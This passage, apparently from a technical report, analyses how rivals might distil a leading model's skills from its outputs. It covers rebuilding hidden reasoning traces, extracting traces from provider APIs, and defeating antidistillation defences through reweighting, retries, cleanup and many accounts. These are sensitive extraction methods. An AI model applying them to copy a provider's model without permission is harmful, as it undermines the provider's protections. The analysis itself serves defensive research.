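A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second, which can make the student worse. In an invented example, if the first term falls from 2.40 to 2.20 and the second rises from 0.10 to 0.35, the student's loss rises from 2.50 to 2.55. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. A larger student that trains on more tokens has a smaller second term, so it can make use of a better teacher.

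They also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the student has enough data and computing power. Distillation is worthwhile only if the teacher already exists or will be useful for something else. A developer that would have to train a teacher just to produce one student would do better to train the student directly. A rival that queries someone else's model is better placed to benefit from distillation, because the demonstrator has already paid to train the teacher.

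These results may not apply to a demonstration. Apple's student models were trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which a rival normally can't see, and the experiment measured how well they predicted ordinary text rather than how well they solved hard problems.

### Rivals just behind and far behind

A rival just behind the leader probably has a base model that can follow the leader's best traces and has most of the knowledge they rely on. Training on a few hundred to a few thousand of these traces might elicit a skill that the rival had not managed to produce, which it could then improve with its own reinforcement learning. A cap of 400 questions therefore offers little protection against such a rival if the answers include full reasoning. But the rival would probably have acquired the skill before long anyway, so the demonstrator loses only some months of its lead.

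A rival far behind the leader has more to gain in principle but can absorb less. Its model may lack the knowledge that the traces rely on, and may learn more from a weaker teacher. The rival can already get suitable traces from open-weight models, so the leader's 400 answers would add little. It would have to pretrain a better model before it could use them.

A rival could also download a strong open-weight model, which anyone with enough processors can fine-tune. A laboratory that is years behind in pretraining can therefore have a student only months behind the leader, so it is risky for a demonstrator to rely on a rival's weakness. The students that failed to learn from long traces in these experiments had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and no state or large company would have to use a student that small. It is not known whether much larger models have similar trouble with subjects such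 as research-level physics.

### Learning long tasks by asking for advice

The experiments so far have used questions that a model answers in a single response. Rivals have mostly sought agentic skills. These are harder to learn by copying finished examples, because the student model soon makes a mistake that the teacher never made and then has no example to follow.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (November 2026) got around this in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* by letting the student model ask for help while it worked. The student was Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and the adviser was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The adviser wrote replies but never carried out a step, and the student didn't see the adviser's probabilities. In one case, a student building a website asked how to arrange the product cards, and the adviser recommended a uniform grid with square images.

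The student made some attempts with the adviser and some without. The program kept the successful attempts in which the student had asked for advice. When the student later tried one of those tasks alone, a second copy of the student read the record of the successful attempt, including the advice, and scored every token of the new one. If the student gave a token the probability *p* and the informed copy gave it *q*, the push on that token was

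$$\ln q-\ln p,$$

up to a limit. For *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.4 this is +1.39, so training makes the token more likely. The method thus turns a few sentences of advice into a correction for every token, much like the ones that a teacher's probabilities would supply. The student also received ordinary rewards for completing tasks.

After the student had made 6,400 attempts, Luo and colleagues tested it without the adviser on 640 tasks in online shopping, programming, AI research, general work and visual design. They also trained versions of the student without parts of the method.

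| Training | Average score without the adviser |
|---|---|
| None | 45.3% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, with no adviser | 54.2% |
| Full method | 59.8% |
| Full method, but without the scoring by the informed copy | 47.5% |
| Full method, but with no adviser, so that the copy read the student's own successes | 52.1% |
| Full method, but with the adviser's replies deleted from the records | 56.9% |
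| Full method, but with replies from a different task in the records | 54.6% |
| The adviser itself | 80.7% |

The full method gained 14.5 points, while reinforcement learning alone gained 8.9. The adviser therefore contributed between 5.6 points, compared with reinforcement learning alone, and 7.7 points, compared with the same method without an adviser. Deleting the replies lowered the score by 2.9 points, but each score has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the drop may be partly chance. The advice also did little lasting good unless the student was trained to retain it. Without the scoring step, the student scored 62.4% when it could ask the adviser and 47.5% when it couldn't.

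On average, the student closed about 41% of the gap to its adviser, but this share varied widely between fields. In visual design, where the gap was small, the student's score rose from 36.0% to 48.2%, close to the adviser's 50.4%. In programming it rose only from 27.3% to 36.7%, while the adviser scored 78.1%. The student also gained about five points on each of two outside tests of programming and computer use.

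These gains took few conversations. When the student was allowed to ask questions, the share of attempts in which it did so peaked at about 55%, so at most about 3,500 of the 6,400 attempts can have involved the adviser. That is nearly nine times the size of a 400-question test but a tiny fraction of the size of the alleged campaigns. The questions also came from the student's own difficulties, which makes each reply more useful to it than an answer to a standard test question. A demonstrator can avoid this by not letting the rival's model ask for advice, since testing the demonstrator's model doesn't require it.

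A rival can instead try to get more out of a fixed set of answers. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) refine a method in which a critic model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and scores the student's attempts. The method can reuse the stored answers throughout training, so the teacher's owner sees no further queries. When Luo and colleagues tried the original version on their agentic tasks, it reached 48.9%, less than reinforcement learning alone.

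### The gap between countries as evidence

The lag of open models does not seem to have shrunk, although Chinese models should be catching up if outputs transfer a lot of skill and Chinese companies have collected millions of them. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* described the lag as roughly constant, and by Raschka's calculation the best open-weight model was still about three months behind in December.

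Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also tried to estimate how much distillation helps. It estimates that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens, whereas MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. From this and some patchy comparisons between models, Epoch guesses that distillation lets a company reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) together. Distillation might therefore make up for a large part of such a disadvantage, but not all of it.

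The lag itself can't confirm this, because a rival can also catch up by inventing better methods, rebuilding what others have announced, or getting more chips. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they do a lot of their own research.

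A steady gap is no more informative. It could mean that distillation contributes little, or that it contributes a lot, but only enough to offset the American advantage in chips.

Measuring the gap in months is also a problem because the result depends on how fast the leader improves. If the best models gain 10 points a year on some scale and the rival is 5 points behind, the lag is six months. If both sides speed up to 20 points a year and the rival stays 5 points behind, the lag falls to three months, though the difference between the models is the same. Benchmarks may also overstate the skill of distilled models, which Epoch AI thinks are more likely to do well on the particular tests their makers had in mind than on work in general. Public scores leave out the models that American companies have not released.

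If Chinese models caught up fastest in the areas where the campaigns concentrated, such as programming and agentic work, either distillation or the companies' own work could explain it. These are also the most valuable skills to sell, so Chinese companies would have put most of their own effort there too.

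## Whether hiding the model's reasoning protects the skill

A rival just behind the leader could learn a good deal from four hundred answers with full reasoning. Providers can limit this by leaving the reasoning out, as the three main American ones already do. This works well if the rival gets only bare numbers, but less well if it still gets worked answers, because another language model can write new reasoning to go with them.

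### What bare answers do to a student

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen3-14B answer 10,000 prompts, including 3,000 in mathematics and 3,000 in programming. Jiang then fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on the full responses and, separately, on responses that a program had cut down to their final answers. Both fine-tuned models were tested on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, and HumanEval+, which has 164 short programming tasks.

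| Student | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4% | 94.5% |
| After training on full responses | 67.8% | 91.5% |
| After training on final answers alone | 31.4% | 93.9% |

When trained on answers without the reasoning, the student lost more than half of its mathematics score but had no comparable drop in programming, where the final answer is the program itself.

Training a student model on bare answers can make it worse. A language model does about the same amount of computing for every token, so it gets through a long calculation by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Suppose the student starts a solution with "First" 90% of the time and with the bare answer "42" 1% of the time. If the training example is only "42", training makes "42" more likely and "First" less likely. After thousands of such corrections, the student answers immediately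 and fails problems it could have solved by writing out the steps.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, observed something similar in four small reasoning models. They fine-tuned the models on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning trace. The models quickly began to leave out their traces. In several cases they still did well when they wrote one, which suggests that they had lost the habit of writing traces more than the ability to reason. Twist and colleagues largely prevented this by changing the loss so that training no longer rewarded leaving out the trace. A competent rival could do the same, so a demonstrator can't count on its answers damaging the rival's model.

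Jiang's experiment is also weaker evidence that hiding the reasoning protects the skill than the drop to 31.4% suggests. Training on the full responses didn't improve the student either, so there was no transfer for hiding to prevent. And the program that removed the reasoning seems to have spoiled many of the answers. When Jiang applied it to the teacher's own test responses, the teacher's score on MATH-500 fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working from a finished response shouldn't change whether its answer is right, so the program probably often extracted the wrong text or left an answer the scorer couldn't read. If it did this to the training data too, the student learned partly from garbled answers.

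The teacher also ran with its separate reasoning mode switched off, so the program removed the worked solution that customers normally see. Commercial providers still show that solution when they hide the reasoning trace.

### Reasoning that remains visible

Allouah and colleagues trained a Llama student with 3 billion parameters on outputs from three commercial models. They compared training on the models' reasoning with training on questions and answers alone, using the school math problems in GSM8K and the harder ones in MATH.

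| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The reasoning described as "traces" was presumably only the providers' summaries. Training on it still raised the student's GSM8K score by about 50 points more than training on answers did. The same student reached about 58% when it trained on the full traces of a small open model, so whatever the providers withheld made little difference here.

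On MATH, though, training on the visible reasoning raised the student's score only one to five points more than training on the answers. The much larger gain on GSM8K may have come mostly from getting the student to write out steps it could already do. A demonstrator would worry more about harder skills, where the summaries helped much less.

Hiding the reasoning seems to matter more when the model carries out tasks. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a student with 9 billion parameters on 2,322 web tasks that Gemini 3 Pro had completed, such as filling in forms or managing an online shop. Each action came with about 1,000 characters of reasoning on average. Training on both the actions and the reasoning raised the student's success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of such tasks, from 31.0% to 41.5%. A student trained on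 the actions alone reached only 33.6%.

Without the reasoning, the student lost three quarters of the gain. The test had 381 tasks, so each score has a margin of error of about five points, and the true share could be much smaller or larger. Still, the result is encouraging for a demonstrator who wants to let a rival watch an agent work without revealing its reasoning.

### Rebuilding a trace from the answer

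The main evidence that hiding a model's reasoning does not protect the skill comes from *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026). Their method, Trace Inversion, uses a second language model to write a long reasoning trace that leads to the first model's answer. The second model is given the question, the answer and, if available, a summary of the reasoning. It has learned what traces look like from an open model whose reasoning is visible.

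The rebuilt trace differs from the hidden one. To measure the resemblance, Zhang and colleagues treated the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 as if it were hidden, then compared the rebuilt traces with the real ones. The rebuilt traces were about 81% as long and scored 53 out of 100 for word overlap. The researchers argue that the resemblance doesn't matter much, since a rival only needs traces that improve its own model.

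The two students were a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The table gives their scores on MATH-500 and on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, when R1 was the hidden model. The examples for rebuilding came from a much weaker open model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, JEEBench |
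|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 17.2% |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% | 45.8% | 18.2% |
| Traces rebuilt from answers | 66.4% | 29.7% | 44.8% | 16.3% |
| Traces rebuilt from answers and summaries | 71.8% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 24.2% |
| R1's real traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Traces rebuilt using the summaries were better training material than anything else the rival could see. Scores fell by five to eight points when the summaries were unavailable, and the Llama student did no better than one trained directly on the answers. A demonstrator can therefore get some protection by withholding summaries as well as traces.

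The "answers" in these experiments included some working. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, GPT-5.4 mini's answer sets up the equations and solves them in a few lines. Jiang found that training the same Qwen student on bare answers reduced its MATH-500 score to 31.4%, while R1's answers left it at 61.0% in these experiments. The training questions differed, but worked answers seem to be much less harmful to a student than bare ones.

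Zhang and colleagues then attacked GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model whose reasoning really is hidden. This time they tried both the small open model and R1 as the source of example traces.

| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
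| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| The small open model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Traces rebuilt with the small model's examples | 73.2% | 31.6% | 48.3% | 16.8% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |
| Traces rebuilt with R1's examples | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |

Training the student directly on what GPT-5.4 mini shows its users either didn't improve it or made it worse. Training on rebuilt traces avoided that damage and improved the student in most cases. Leaving out the summaries lowered the scores in the last row by two to five points.

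More queries also helped. The Qwen student scored 67.0% on MATH-500 after 5,000 queries, which was worse than before any training, but 80.8% after 15,000. Its JEEBench score rose from 38.8% to 44.5% over the same range. Ten thousand queries cost $173.28, so the price would not deter a rival.

### How much came from the hidden model

These results show that a rival can turn worked answers into useful training data, but not that the student acquired much of GPT-5.4 mini's skill.

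R1 is a free model, and it is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests (91.6% against 91.4% on MATH-500, and 87.1% against 85.1% on JEEBench). A rival could train on R1's own traces instead. The rebuilt traces did better than R1's in one of the four comparisons, equally well in another and worse in the remaining two, so the rival would have paid for 10,000 queries without a reliable gain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a strong open model can be as good a source, and expect their method to be most useful when the hidden model is far ahead of anything the rival has.

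The version with the small open model is closer to that situation. For the Qwen student, training on the rebuilt traces gave scores 10 points higher on MATH-500 and 12 points higher on JEEBench than training on the small model's own traces. For the Llama student, the two were about level on MATH-500, and the rebuilt traces were nearly six points ahead on JEEBench. GPT-5.4 mini's answers may well explain the difference. However, the model that wrote the rebuilt traces had 7 billion parameters and the small open model only 1.5 billion, so some of the improvement could be due to the larger model producing better traces.

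The gains are also much smaller when measured against the students' scores before training, at 2.0 and 3.3 points for Qwen and 6.2 and 0.2 for Llama. The same procedure worked about as well for Qwen and better for Llama when R1 supplied the answers and summaries, so the experiments didn't require a model that the rival couldn't download.

Training on traces rebuilt with R1's examples did not improve programming scores on LiveCodeBench. The Qwen student stayed at 28.9%, and Llama fell from 13.1% to 10.0%. Llama did no better with R1's real traces, so Zhang and colleagues suspect a mismatch between mathematical reasoning and what the test requires. When they removed the reasoning from Llama's programming examples and kept only the code, its score on HumanEval+ rose from 20.7% to 51.2%, though it did worse on LiveCodeBench's longer problems.

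Both students were also small, and neither started as a reasoning model. A serious rival would start from a much stronger model, which could lose more of its existing ability in training.

### Why reasoning toward a known answer can do harm

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, studied a student model that could already reason well. They had Qwen3-8B write two sets of solutions to 935 mathematics problems. For the first set, the model saw only the question. For the second, it also saw the correct answer and was asked to write reasoning that led to it. They kept only the solutions with correct final answers and trained a copy of the model on each set.

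The copy trained on ordinary solutions scored 95.1% on MATH-500, almost the same as before training, while the copy trained on reasoning toward a known answer scored 78.9%. On AIME they scored 71.7% and 44.4%, and on two programming tests the gap was about nine points. There was no such gap on multiple-choice questions, which need little derivation.

A model that starts with the answer tends to state it early and justify it afterwards. In the second set, 47% of the solutions mentioned the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% in the first set. The student learns to do the same, but in a test it has no answer to start from, so it commits to one too early or keeps writing without reaching a conclusion. The student trained on the second set gave no answer to 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the student trained on the first.

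Any method that rebuilds traces from the answer could have the same flaw, but this is not a reliable defence because a careful rival could find and fix it. Most of the harm came from the request to argue toward the answer. When the answer was visible but the instructions were neutral, the loss shrank to about one point. Lee and colleagues also reversed most of the damage in the worst solutions by deleting the one line in which the answer first appeared.

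Poorly rebuilt traces can damage a strong student model but still help a weak one. A weaker reasoning model scored 79.6% before training, 82.4% after training on the flawed solutions, and 89.7% after training on the good ones.

### Later attempts to rebuild or replace traces

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) improved on Trace Inversion within months. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, they trained a single model to rebuild any other model's reasoning traces from its final response alone, even for models it had never seen. With answers from a DeepSeek model, their method raised the GSM8K score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student from 27.2% to 57.9%. Trace Inversion, which they reproduced without summaries, raised the score to only 28.5%.

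Another test used answers from GPT-5.6-Luna, a commercial model that hides its reasoning. Training the student on the rebuilt reasoning traces instead of the visible responses raised its score by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 6.4 points on MATH-500.

The student often learned more from rebuilt traces than from real ones. On GSM8K, it scored 49.3% after training on DeepSeek's own traces, nearly nine points lower than with rebuilt traces. This may be because the student was small. Small students tend to do badly with long traces from strong teachers, and the model that wrote the rebuilt traces had only 4 billion parameters, so its reasoning was probably easier to follow. The advantage might disappear with a large student. Some other scores mean little. On GPQA, which normally has four options per question, the students trained on rebuilt traces scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

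In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) took 5,000 examples of Anthropic's Fable 5 model working on programming tasks, kept the answers, and replaced the reasoning that came with them with reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. After training on these examples, the student scored 68.3% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% on MBPP+, another programming test. When trained on the original reasoning instead, it scored 64.6% and 52.4%.

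The difference on HumanEval+ is six problems out of 164, and Wang ran each version once. During the run with Fable 5's own reasoning, the student's score on that test fell from 66.5% to 33.5% and then climbed back, so a gap of a few points at the end could easily be chance. That reasoning came from a public dataset and may not have been Fable 5's full reasoning, since Anthropic's interface returns summaries at most. Wang also offers replacement traces as a data service, so has an interest in the result.

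Unlike the other experiments, *TraceForge* includes a hidden model well ahead of the open ones. When the student learned from the answers and traces of Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in its own family, it scored only 47.0% on HumanEval+ and 24.6% on MBPP+. This hints that Fable 5's answers contributed something the rival couldn't have got from its own models. But the two versions differed in reasoning as well as answers, and the student trained on Qwen3.8-Max had begun to repeat itself in loops, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the answers.

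In the same experiments, the results depended heavily on the method. With answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, Wang's replacement traces brought the student to 59.2% on HumanEval+, while Trace Inversion left it at 3.7%. One method's failure gives a demonstrator little assurance if another works on the same answers.

Hidden reasoning can also leak more directly. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported that outsiders could obtain hidden traces from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's services, a flaw they had disclosed to the providers. In *RECAST* (October 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues tried three published extraction methods on Claude Sonnet 5.5 through a standard interface and got no reasoning from any of them. They instead built a system that writes a rationale from the final answer, and they describe this rationale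 as a proxy for the hidden reasoning. They tested the system on a single mathematics problem and report no gains on benchmarks.

### What worked answers still give away

A demonstrator who shows worked answers but hides the reasoning behind them should assume that a capable rival can supply it. A rival with a good reasoning model may not need a special method. It can give its model the worked answer as a hint, have it write out the full solution, and keep the versions that prove correct. Li, Guo and colleagues found that small student models shown part of a correct solution could usually finish it, and a larger model given the whole outline should do better. That might be enough to start reinforcement learning on problems the rival's model had never solved.

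The rival still wouldn't see how the demonstrator's model found the approach, what it tried first or why it gave up on the alternatives. This hardly matters for school mathematics, where every strong model already knows the approaches, but on research problems finding the approach could be most of the skill. None of these experiments combined a large student, a far stronger model with hidden reasoning, and research-level problems, so hiding the reasoning could protect the skill much better in that case than the published results suggest.

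Hiding the reasoning also works better with a limit on the number of questions. The smallest set of rebuilt traces that clearly helped a student had 1,250 examples, and that student was a tiny model with a lot of room to improve. Even with the reasoning visible, Lù and Reddy's student gained only about one point from 285 completed tasks and six points from 715. Nobody has shown a substantial gain from 400 worked answers without their traces, but nobody seems to have tried this with a large student, and the thousand traces in *s1* had a big effect on a 32-billion-parameter model.

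For some tests the demonstrator can show even less. If the rival brings mathematics problems whose answers it already knows, the model can reply with just the final number. The rival then learns only whether the model solved the problem, about as much as it would learn from a pass mark, and doesn't have to trust anyone else's marking. This doesn't work for a program or a proof that the rival insists on reading.

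## Whether outputs can be altered so that they convince but do not teach

If the rival insists on reading the model's work, the demonstrator can still alter the text. Antidistillation aims to produce text that a person can follow but a student model learns little from. Researchers have tried several methods since 2025, and in most tests, students trained on the altered text as received scored lower. But a rival can recover much of the loss by cleaning up the text, asking again or training its model further. Strong alterations also make the demonstrator's model look worse, which defeats the purpose of showing it.

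### Steering the model away from tokens that teach

A language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and some make better training material than others. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed choosing among them to harm the student, the model a rival trains on the outputs. The demonstrator can't know which student the rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in.

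The obvious procedure would be to train the stand-in on every possible next token in turn and see whether it gets worse at a set of test problems. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, this is hopelessly slow. Savani and colleagues instead make a second copy of the stand-in and nudge its parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the test problems. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, then training on that token pushes the original toward the worse copy. Each token's score is

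$$\Delta = \frac{\ln p_{\text{worse}}-\ln p_{\text{stand-in}}}{\epsilon},$$

where ε is the size of the nudge. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to its usual one times $e^{\lambda\Delta}$, and λ sets how strong the alteration is. Suppose the teacher would normally write "so" 60% of the time and "hence" 40%, and λΔ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "hence". It now writes "so" only 36% of the time.

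The teacher in the experiments had 7 billion parameters. The stand-in and the student had 3 billion each but came from different model families. The student ended up worse than before training, while the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. Making the teacher's word choice more random did the same damage to the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

The altered traces often look strange. One printed example comes from a setting at which the teacher solved 82% of problems. It reads normally until the end, where it calls the girl in the problem "Stingy Betty" and adds the stray word "beverage". A trace from a setting at which the teacher solved 71% opens with "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber" and an apology that the model isn't designed for sales calculations, then solves the problem correctly. A reader could confirm the answer but would be unlikely to believe that a leading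 model wrote the trace.

### Rewriting a finished trace

The demonstrator can also let the model write normally, then edit the reasoning but not the answer. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that is meant to keep everything a human reader would want. The method removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it.

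Both changes exploit a difference between how people read text and how models learn from it. Self-talk tells a reader little, but student models give it low probability, and unlikely tokens cause the largest corrections in training. If a student gave a token a probability of 0.1, the push on that token's score is +0.9, compared with +0.05 at a probability of 0.95. People are used to reading a theorem before its proof, but a model that learns to write the conclusion first has to guess it. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in student models trained on reasoning toward a known answer.

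The table compares Qwen2.5 students trained on original and rewritten traces. The averages cover two mathematics tests, a programming test and a science test.

| Student and training set | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, rewritten | Average, original | Average, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 17,000 traces | 32.7% | 22.1% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, 114,000 traces | 46.7% | 28.5% | 56.1% | 43.6% |
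| 14 billion parameters, 17,000 traces | 43.8% | 25.8% | 60.8% | 49.8% |
| 32 billion parameters, 17,000 traces | 54.2% | 46.9% | 69.8% | 63.7% |

The smaller student learned less from 114,000 rewritten traces than from 17,000 original ones, so a rival couldn't make up the loss by collecting more traces. In a small survey, most readers found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. But the largest student, the closest to what a serious rival would use, lost only about six points on average. It scored 46.9% on AIME, far above the 26.7% that Muennighoff and colleagues measured for a sibling of the same model before any such training.

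*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more damaging method. A large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote the traces of a 7-billion-parameter teacher, following instructions proposed by another model. The researchers kept the instructions that most harmed a set of stand-in students. Students trained on traces rewritten with the best instructions scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, up to 61.3% lower than students trained on the original traces. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training made the students perform even worse.

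The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriting model corrected its mistakes. A laboratory that demonstrates its best model has no stronger model to correct its mistakes. The students were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters. Allouah and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting can considerably lower the quality of the traces.

### Making the changes hard to notice

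A rival that can spot altered outputs can discard them or ask again. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, therefore changed as little as possible. They used the model's attention (the mechanism that links each part of a text to earlier parts) to find the few sentences that later parts of a trace refer to most. They then deleted some of them, starting with sentences that express doubt, make a plan or check a result. They left the problem setup and the final answer in place.

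On GSM8K, and with most students on MATH, deleting more sentences from the traces lowered the student's accuracy further but didn't change the teacher's answers. The method failed on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, where the deletions made no difference to the students. It also failed on MATH with a Llama student of about 1 billion parameters, perhaps because that student had learned little from the original traces.

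The deletions are hard to notice only when there are few of them. A judge model rated the original GSM8K traces 4.89 out of 5 overall for coherence, fluency and completeness. The rating fell to 4.68 after five deletions, 3.12 after ten and 1.06 after thirty. The longer MATH traces scored higher, with 4.05 after ten deletions and 2.56 after thirty. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that preserving the teacher's accuracy isn't enough if its reasoning becomes hard to use.

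### The distillation game

All these methods assume that the student learns equally from everything it receives. Allouah and colleagues drop this assumption and treat the problem as a game. Each possible output to a prompt has a training value, which measures how much it would help the student. The teacher shifts its output probabilities to lower the average training value, and the student then chooses which outputs to emphasise in order to raise it. Both are limited in how far they may move from their starting points.

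They prove that each side's best response has a simple form. The teacher's is

$$\pi_{\text{released}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{usual}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)},$$

and the student's is

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{released}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}.$$

The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A larger λ lets the teacher stray further from its usual behaviour, and a larger η lets the student be more selective.

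Suppose a model could answer a problem in three ways, and both λ and η are 1.

| Output | Training value | Usual probability | Released probability | Student's weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation | 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Short derivation | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Answer with hardly any explanation | 0 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Average value | | 1.30 | 0.65 | 1.30 |

The teacher multiplies its usual probabilities by $e^{-2}$, $e^{-1}$ and 1, which gives 0.068, 0.110 and 0.200, and divides each result by their sum, 0.378. This halves the average value. The student multiplies by $e^{2}$, $e^{1}$ and 1, which cancels the teacher's factors and leaves the student where it would have been without the defence.

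In practice the student does this by counting each full derivation about 7.4 times as much in training as an answer with hardly any explanation. It still has fewer full derivations than before, so it relies more heavily on each one, including its quirks and mistakes. Statisticians measure this cost with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

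where $w_i$ is the weight of example *i*. In this case it comes to 56% of the real number, so 1,000 released outputs are worth about 560 ordinary ones. The cost rises steeply with the strength of the alteration. At λ = 3, full derivations make up only 0.6% of the outputs, and 1,000 outputs are worth about 22 to a student that tries to undo the change. A rival that received 400 answers would expect about two full derivations among them, and no weighting can bring back an output that never appeared.

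Altering outputs works best when their number is also capped. But at λ = 3, 93% of the released outputs would be answers with hardly any explanation, so a demonstrator could get nearly the same result by leaving the explanations out.

Savani and colleagues' method corresponds to one way of estimating *v*. Allouah and colleagues propose another that needs less compute, in which an output is valuable if the teacher assigns it a much higher probability than a small stand-in model does. The teacher's best response then amounts to blending its probabilities with the stand-in's, so in effect it writes a little more like a weaker model.

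They tested both defences with the same teacher and student that Savani and colleagues used. An ordinary student trained on all traces equally, while an adaptive one gave more weight to traces that, by its own estimate, would also help it with a separate set of problems.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
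| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, blending | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, blending | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

When the teacher used antidistillation sampling, the adaptive student scored about 50% higher than the ordinary one on both tests. On GSM8K, the defence lowered the accuracy of both the teacher and the adaptive student by about five points each, and generation took nearly three times as long as usual. Blending did slightly better and left the traces more readable, but neither defence prevented most of the transfer on GSM8K. The adaptive student only reweighted traces it already had, so a rival that also asked further questions or rewrote the traces might have recovered more.

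### Asking again, and asking from many accounts

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against attackers who had some of these options. Good prompts are hard to write, but sending one again costs little, and anything the attacker does on its own computers is free.

The attackers had 5,231 GSM8K problems. When they asked each one only once, they recovered much of the lost accuracy by deleting the repetitive passages that the defence tends to produce. This was enough to bring the student above its untrained score at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. When they made twice as many queries as there were problems, partly to ask again after wrong answers, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings.

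The stronger settings gave better protection against attackers limited to a fixed number of queries, but they also made the service worse for honest customers, who have to ask again when the altered model gets something wrong. Libon and colleagues therefore allowed the attackers as many retries as an honest customer would need, which was enough for a nearly complete recovery at the stronger settings. Letting the attackers make every response begin with the word "First" added about another five points, apparently because a sensible opening helps keep the rest of the response sensible.

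A demonstrator can refuse repeated questions and write its own openings, but it can't stop the rival from deleting nonsense.

Many distillers spread their questions over hundreds of accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make this less useful without altering any single customer's answers. A language model chooses its tokens partly with random numbers, which a program generates from a starting number called a seed. In this method, the seed depends on what a question is about and how often that account has asked about it before. The answers within one account are still independent of each other, but if two accounts each ask a similar question for the third time, for example, they get the same random numbers, so their answers are related.

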